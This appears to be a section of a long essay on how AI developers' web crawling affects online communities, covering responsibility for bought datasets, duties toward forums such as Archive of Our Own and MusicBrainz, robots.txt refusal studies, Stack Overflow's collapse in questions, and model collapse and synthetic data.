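An AI assistant's benefits to the public can't justify knocking a forum offline, because the company could have built the same assistant by fetching the pages more slowly or taking a bulk download. Those benefits are a better argument for allowing training at all, especially on writing that people posted to help strangers.

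### Data bought from scrapers

Companies sometimes blame a supplier. Pixel Envy's *When All You Have Is a Robots.txt Hammer* reports that Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed a third-party crawler in one dispute and denied wrongdoing. How far a supplier's involvement excuses a company depends on what the company bought and which duty is in question.

A developer that orders a fresh crawl is responsible for the load it puts on a forum, because the developer chose the job and paid for it. A developer that buys a finished dataset didn't cause the visits that produced it, but its money helps pay for the next crawl. A developer that downloads pages from Common Crawl adds nothing to the forum's load.

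Consent works differently, because what matters is who uses the writing. If a fan writer has refused AI training, it doesn't matter to the writer whether the developer or a contractor fetched the story. IBM took the Flickr photographs from an existing collection, yet the photographers reasonably directed their complaints at IBM. The same goes for fair play, since Jones would still owe for the water if he paid someone else to carry it.

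A developer that buys crawled data may not know where it came from, but it can ask. The contract could require the seller to list the sites it crawled, record each site's robots.txt on the day of the visit, state its crawling rate and pass on removal requests. A seller that routes its crawlers through home internet connections to hide its customers will probably refuse. That refusal is reason enough to buy elsewhere, and a developer that buys anyway can't plausibly plead ignorance.

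### Seven duties

The five ideas agree on some duties and disagree on others:

| Duty | Open publishing | Avoiding costs to others | Consent | Fair play | Commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the crawler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit its rate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use bulk downloads | Yes | Yes | Only if members agreed | Yes | Yes |
| Honour refusals | Mostly | If about load | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for research and archives |
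| Credit sources | No | No | If the community expects it | Yes | Yes |
| Share costs | No | For costs it causes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for the writing | No | No | If members ask for it | Rarely | Rarely |

The duty to identify crawlers truthfully has support everywhere, because hosts can't refuse, slow down or bill a crawler they can't recognise. Even a developer that believes only in open publishing should therefore stop disguising its crawlers. Payment for the writing has the least support, because the case for it depends mostly on members wanting to sell, and many don't.

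Developers' public promises cover collecting training data better than fetching pages for users. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others publish their crawlers' names, and those that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's AI code of practice have promised to follow robots.txt when they collect training data. Anthropic also follows it when it fetches pages at a user's request, while OpenAI and Google largely don't.

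Developers promise much less about limiting server load than about respecting a host's refusal to be crawled. Hosts can refuse through several published procedures, but if their server is failing, they usually have an email address at best. Anthropic will wait between requests if a site tells it to, but the host has to know about the instruction and choose the delay. Most assistants can credit the pages they look up by linking to them. Developers contribute to hosting costs mainly for organisations large enough to negotiate a contract.

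### A fan archive and an open database

At Archive of Our Own, consent matters most. A considerate developer would leave out of its training data any story whose writer hadn't opted in, and would also remove such stories from data it got from Common Crawl or a data seller. It would check especially for nyuuzyou's dataset of 12.6 million works, since copies are still in circulation. The organisation that runs the archive can refuse AI training on its writers' behalf, but it shouldn't give consent for them. Writers could decide through a setting on each story, like the one that restricts it to registered users.

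Money would be a poor way to repay fan writers, because they have a custom against charging for their stories and an offer to pay might offend them. Crediting them also needs care, since an assistant that names the author of an explicit story in reply to a stranger's question could expose someone who never expected to be found that way. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan pass on the advice that scholars should ask before quoting a fan's story, and leave out the link if they can't get permission.

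MusicBrainz's data is free for any use, so a developer doesn't need to ask permission. It should download the complete files and follow the live feed for changes instead of crawling individual pages. If it makes money from the data, it should contribute to the cost of the servers as MetaBrainz requests, even though the licence doesn't require it. A developer that has already overloaded the site could start by paying for the hours MetaBrainz staff spent on the problem.

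## How crawling affects the future supply of human writing

Developers may have less human writing to collect in future if communities lose their readers to AI assistants or close their pages to keep crawlers out. AI can reduce the supply in three ways: hosts can make existing writing harder to collect, people can publish less of what they know, and AI text can get mixed in with human writing. Crawlers are a main reason hosts restrict access. When people stop posting, the more likely reason is that an assistant has already answered their question.

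### Refusals since 2023

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined 14,000 websites whose text had gone into three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used the Wayback Machine to recover each site's robots.txt and terms of service for each month from January 2016 to April 2024. They measured text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process.

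In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites whose robots.txt completely refused at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the roughly 4,000 largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites changed most, but forums and social media also contributed. Terms of service restricted more text than robots.txt did, since sites whose terms restricted crawling supplied about 45% of C4's text.

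Most developers faced fewer refusals than these totals suggest, because the totals include every site that refused at least one crawler. Sites that refused OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.1% for Meta. In their robots.txt files, 4.5% of sites refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic doesn't recognise, but didn't refuse its crawler, ClaudeBot. Small sites also refused less often. In a random sample, which probably resembles hobby forums better than the largest sources do, only 3.4% had a full refusal.

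These figures are more than two years old. Longpre and colleagues forecast that refusals would cover another 2–4% of the text by April 2025, for a total of about 7–11%. In January 2025 a Swiss research team found that refusals covered 8% of a different collection, FineWeb-Edu, which fits the forecast, although that collection is weighted towards educational pages. Refusals have probably increased since then, partly because Cloudflare now blocks training crawlers by default on new customers' pages with advertising. Nobody seems to have repeated the full audit for 2026.

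### What models lose when developers honour refusals

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measures how respecting every refusal affects a model's performance. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, the Swiss team behind the paper, trained the same small language model twice, on 100 billion tokens each time. The first run drew on all of FineWeb-Edu, while the second excluded every site that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, even if Common Crawl had copied its pages years before the refusal. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5% and the model trained without those sites averaged 42.8%.

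The model trained with pages left out was ahead only because of one test, so its lead doesn't show that leaving pages out improved it. On that test, which involves working out what a word in a sentence refers to, it scored 57.5% and the model trained on everything scored 52.2%. Guessing would get 50%. Without that test, the model trained on everything would have been ahead by 0.3 points. Differences this small are probably noise.

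Fan and colleagues then removed another 1,158 news publishers, and the average was still 42.6%. Other sites had republished the articles or reported the same facts. Without the refusing sites, 0.27% of documents in the collection still shared a long passage with the New York Times, down from 0.35%. Refusals therefore harm developers less, but copies of a writer's text may stay in the data even after the writer refuses training.

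Medicine was the clearest exception. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and, for the last stage of training, added back medical sites that had refused crawlers. Its score rose from 44.5% to 46.9% on questions about public health and science, and from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research. The gain was much less clear in a shorter training run.

These models had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and leading models are far larger. A small model retains little about rare subjects, so removing a page about one from its training data makes little difference. The general tests also don't cover specialist subjects such as obscure map projections. The experiment is good evidence that developers could have honoured the refusals of early 2025 without harming a model's general ability, but much weaker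 evidence that they can do without specialist forums.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Refusals only hide writing from crawlers, but on Stack Overflow some people stopped writing in public. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared the site with four others that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled badly, and two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT.

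The comparison removes changes that affected all five sites. For example, if posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and 7% on the comparison sites, the relative fall would be about 25%. The researchers found an average relative fall of 15% in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, growing to about 25% by the end of April 2023. They consider 25% a minimum, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too.

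The number of posts fell most for popular programming languages such as Python, for which ChatGPT had the most material to learn from. Posts received about as many votes as before, so Stack Overflow was losing good questions as well as bad ones.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used the traffic of other popular websites to estimate how many visits Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT. Actual visits were about a million a day below the estimate, a difference of roughly 12%. Questions on the 50 most popular topics also fell markedly compared with the same months a year earlier. Reddit's communities on the same topics showed no decline, which the researchers attribute to stronger social ties there.

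The two studies have different findings on newcomers. Burtch and colleagues found that newer accounts were the most likely to drop out. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data, posts by first-time users fell by only about 8%, while posts by people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by more than 20%. The difference matters for the site's future because some newcomers would have become regulars.

### The collapse in questions by 2026

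Both studies end in the first half of 2023, when most of the decline was still to come. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives later counts from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

The count of questions for July 2026 was 1,442, which is 99.3% lower than in the record month, March 2014. The true fall is probably steeper, because the counts leave out deleted questions and the site has had longer to delete old ones.

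Poleg warns in *Questions Humans Still Ask* against attributing all of this to AI. The decline began well before ChatGPT, and in 2023 volunteer moderators went on strike over the site's policy on AI-written posts. Many people had also complained for years that the site was hostile to beginners. But the older trend explains only a small part of the fall. Questions fell by about 8% a year between 2016 and 2022, and at that rate the site would have received about 1.05 million in 2025, nearly ten times the actual number. AI assistants are the most plausible cause of most of the gap, though people also have less reason to ask when fewer people are answering.

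Basic questions disappeared fastest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort a sample of questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from subjects that already had plenty of material on the site.

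The number of advanced questions also appears to have fallen, by almost nine tenths, even though their share rose. If 15% of the questions in an average month of 2022 were advanced, there were about 16,700 of them. If 53.8% of the 3,314 questions the site received in December 2025 were advanced, there were about 1,800. Han and colleagues' main analysis covers only questions about Python, so these shares may not fit the whole site.

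Stack Overflow replies that its critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge, in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, but some came to check what an AI had told them. The survey mostly reaches people who still follow the site, so it probably understates how many have left. More than 30,000 people took part, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), compared with 89,184 in 2023. The old answers are still there, but the company doesn't explain in its reply where new ones will come from.

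Programmers may also be sharing less in other places. *Coding Alone?*, a study of GitHub, compared developers with their own earlier activity and found that their output had become less closely tied to their participation in public reviews and comments. They can get more done without writing as much for others to read.

### Reddit and Wikipedia

Posting hasn't fallen at every site as it has at Stack Overflow. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, such as legal or technical help, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to those in the hobby communities. The margin of error includes zero but excludes a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

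They also repeated the calculation for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. Activity in different kinds of communities was often diverging anyway, by as much as the effects other researchers had reported. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at the same rate for years. This divergence is a good reason to distrust small effects in studies without a close comparison group, but it can't explain the more than 90% fall in Stack Overflow's questions between 2022 and 2025.

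The study offers hobby forums limited reassurance because it used hobby communities as the comparison group. If ChatGPT had reduced knitting posts and legal advice posts equally, the calculation would have shown no effect. Reddit is also a huge platform whose visibility in Google changed during the study period, so a small independent forum might have fared differently.

Wikipedia's human readership has fallen only slightly so far. PPC Land reports that visits by people fell by 8% in a year, while total visits rose because of crawlers. The 8% figure is uncertain because the Wikimedia Foundation has sometimes mistaken bots for people. A drop in readers also does not necessarily reduce edits right away.

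The declines on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia have mostly to do with AI answers replacing visits, not with crawling. Programmers would have taken their questions to ChatGPT even if every crawler had followed robots.txt and waited a minute between requests. The evidence on crawling comes mainly from refusals and from hosts who closed their forums or put up login walls. Members may post just as often behind a login wall, but the public can't see what they write.

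### A simple model of readers and members

The two causes can still add up on a single forum. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Suppose 20,000 people read the map forum each month, one in 1,000 of them joins, and 2% of members leave. Then:

members next month = members now + 0.001 × readers − 0.02 × members now

Membership settles where as many people join as leave. With 20 people joining each month, that happens at 20 ÷ 0.02, or 1,000 members. If assistants take some of the readers away and both rates stay the same, membership shrinks slowly:

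| Fall in readers | New members a month | Members after 1 year | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 8% | 18.4 | 983 | 944 | 920 |
| 50% | 10 | 892 | 649 | 500 |
| 90% | 2 | 806 | 368 | 100 |

A year after a forum loses half its readers, it still has almost 90% of its members, so its host could easily miss the problem until it is well advanced.

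In the model, crawlers reduce membership by causing outages that make members leave. If outages raise the leaving rate from 2% to 2.5%, membership eventually falls to 800, even if the number of readers stays the same. If the number of readers also halves, membership falls to 400. A login wall might reduce the outages, but it also reduces the number of readers.

The assumption that every reader is equally likely to join is doubtful. People who only want one formula are the easiest for an assistant to serve, and perhaps the least likely to join. If the lost half of the readers would have supplied only four of the 20 new members, 16 would still join each month and membership would settle at 800, not 500. But some members may first have come with a simple question. Sharma, a researcher quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, says routine questions bring sites like Stack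 Overflow their traffic.

The model also can't reproduce Stack Overflow's decline. With no new members, a forum that loses 2% of its members a month still has almost half of them after three years. New questions on Stack Overflow fell by more than 90% in that time, so either its users come and go much faster or people who already had accounts stopped asking.

### Why writing from before ChatGPT is valuable

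New posts are also harder to trust as examples of human writing. A person almost certainly wrote a post from 2019, but an AI model may have written one from 2026. Ryabitsev considers the old Linux archives valuable for training for this reason, and old forum threads have the same advantage if nobody has edited them since.

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* describes AI text that exists only to attract search engines or advertising, and networks of false accounts that use AI text to promote an opinion or a product. The paper raises the concern that such text will crowd people out of online forums and gradually replace human writing as data.

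Nobody knows what share of forum posts AI now writes. Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software on 274,411 Reddit posts and estimated that the AI-written share had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. Their method measures only the difference between the groups, so the total AI-written share could be much higher in both.

Short replies are especially hard to identify as human or AI. Given one comment by a person and one by GLM-5.2, the newest of the four models tested, the better of the two detectors would rate the AI comment as more machine-like only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who relied on such a filter would keep a lot of AI text and discard a lot of human writing.

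### Model collapse

If models learn from the output of earlier models, rare material can disappear over successive generations, a process researchers call model collapse. Suppose one forum post in 1,000 mentions an obscure projection. A sample of 1,000 posts has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. A model that learned only from a sample without any such posts would never mention the projection, and neither would a successor that learned only from that model. Each generation may lose more rare material, while common material makes up a growing share of the output.

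In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained a series of successors, each on text generated by the previous model. Their output got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round.

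*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that model collapse largely goes away if developers add AI text to the human text instead of replacing it. In the paper's simplest mathematical version, the error grows in proportion to the number of model generations when the data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value when the old data is kept.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare training on AI text to making a photocopy of a photocopy. The comparison fits if the original is gone, but developers have every reason to keep the human writing they already have. Those archives should protect models from outright collapse, though they contain nothing about what happened after people stopped adding to them.

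### What developers use instead

The best evidence against a shortage is that AI models improved rapidly through 2026, while more sites refused crawlers and Stack Overflow came to receive almost no new questions. AI developers have at least three substitutes for newly scraped text.

One alternative to crawled writing is synthetic data, which an existing model writes for training. A model might turn one explanation of a map projection into 50 exercises with different numbers. Developers can also use tasks that a computer checks automatically. The model attempts a programming problem many times, a test program runs each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This can produce solutions that no person has posted. Finally, developers can pay experts to write answers and judge the model's work.

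These methods work best where people or software can tell a good answer from a bad one. Programming is well suited to them, which may be why models have kept getting better at code even though new questions on Stack Overflow have nearly disappeared. An AI agent can install a new program, run it and find out for itself why it crashes. Stack Overflow has started a site where agents share and verify solutions, so even the public record of software problems may no longer depend on people.

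The rapid progress of AI models is strong evidence against the prediction that refusals would soon halt AI development. It doesn't prove that human writing has stopped mattering, because developers still had the old archives, including copies of many pages whose owners have since refused crawlers, and they greatly increased their spending on computing power. Models might have improved even faster with new posts from specialists.

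### What the substitutes can't supply

Synthetic data can rearrange the information a model already has about ferries, but it can't reveal that the boat to a particular island stops running when the wind is from the north. Someone has to observe that and write it down. The same is true of a 1987 synthesiser that hums after an hour because one part overheats. The fault may not be in the manufacturer's manual, no test program can check the repair, and an AI developer is unlikely to pay an expert to investigate it, but three owners on a hobby forum might solve it in an evening.

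New subjects create similar gaps. Han and colleagues found that the tag for OpenAI's programming interface, which hardly anyone used before ChatGPT, rose from 0.008% to 0.150% of their data. Many of those questions could not have been answered from an archive that ended before 2022. An assistant can find recent information by searching the web, but only if someone has published it on a page the assistant is allowed to open.

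Assistants have one new source of information about such problems, their own users. A person who describes the humming synthesiser to ChatGPT and later reports which repair worked has written much the same thing as a forum member would. But the record stays with OpenAI. Other owners can't read it, correct it or add to it, and other developers can't learn from it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fear that this will strengthen whichever company already has the most users. In that case people would still write, but the public would lose access to much of their writing.

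Longpre and colleagues found that more than 30% of requests in a sample of ChatGPT conversations were for creative writing, which is scarce in large web collections. The sample came from a technical website and probably doesn't represent users in general, but it suggests that fan fiction may be more valuable to developers than its small share of the web implies. A model can produce any number of stories, but no automatic test can reliably identify those worth reading.

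### Who loses most from refusals

Large developers can make up for communities' refusals to be crawled more easily than universities and open projects can. They have old copies of the text, conversations with users, and enough money for licences or experts. If experts charge $75 an hour and write two answers an hour, 10,000 answers would cost $375,000. That is little for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on licences, but it could use up a university lab's whole budget.

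Most academic projects depend on Common Crawl instead of crawling the web themselves. In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, sites that refused Common Crawl supplied 13.3% of the text from C4's largest sources. Sites that refused Anthropic supplied the same share, and sites that refused Meta supplied less than a third as much. Refusing Common Crawl also affects research outside AI, since more than 10,000 research articles in many fields cite it.

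Open projects are also easier to hold to their promises, because anyone can check their published training data for pages from a site that has refused.

The experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that this disadvantage is modest for general knowledge, at least with the refusals in place in early 2025. It is probably larger in specialist fields, where few other sites repeat the same information. If the map forum refuses Common Crawl, a university group studying how people explain map projections may lose its only practical source of the threads, while a company that copied them in 2021 can keep training on them.
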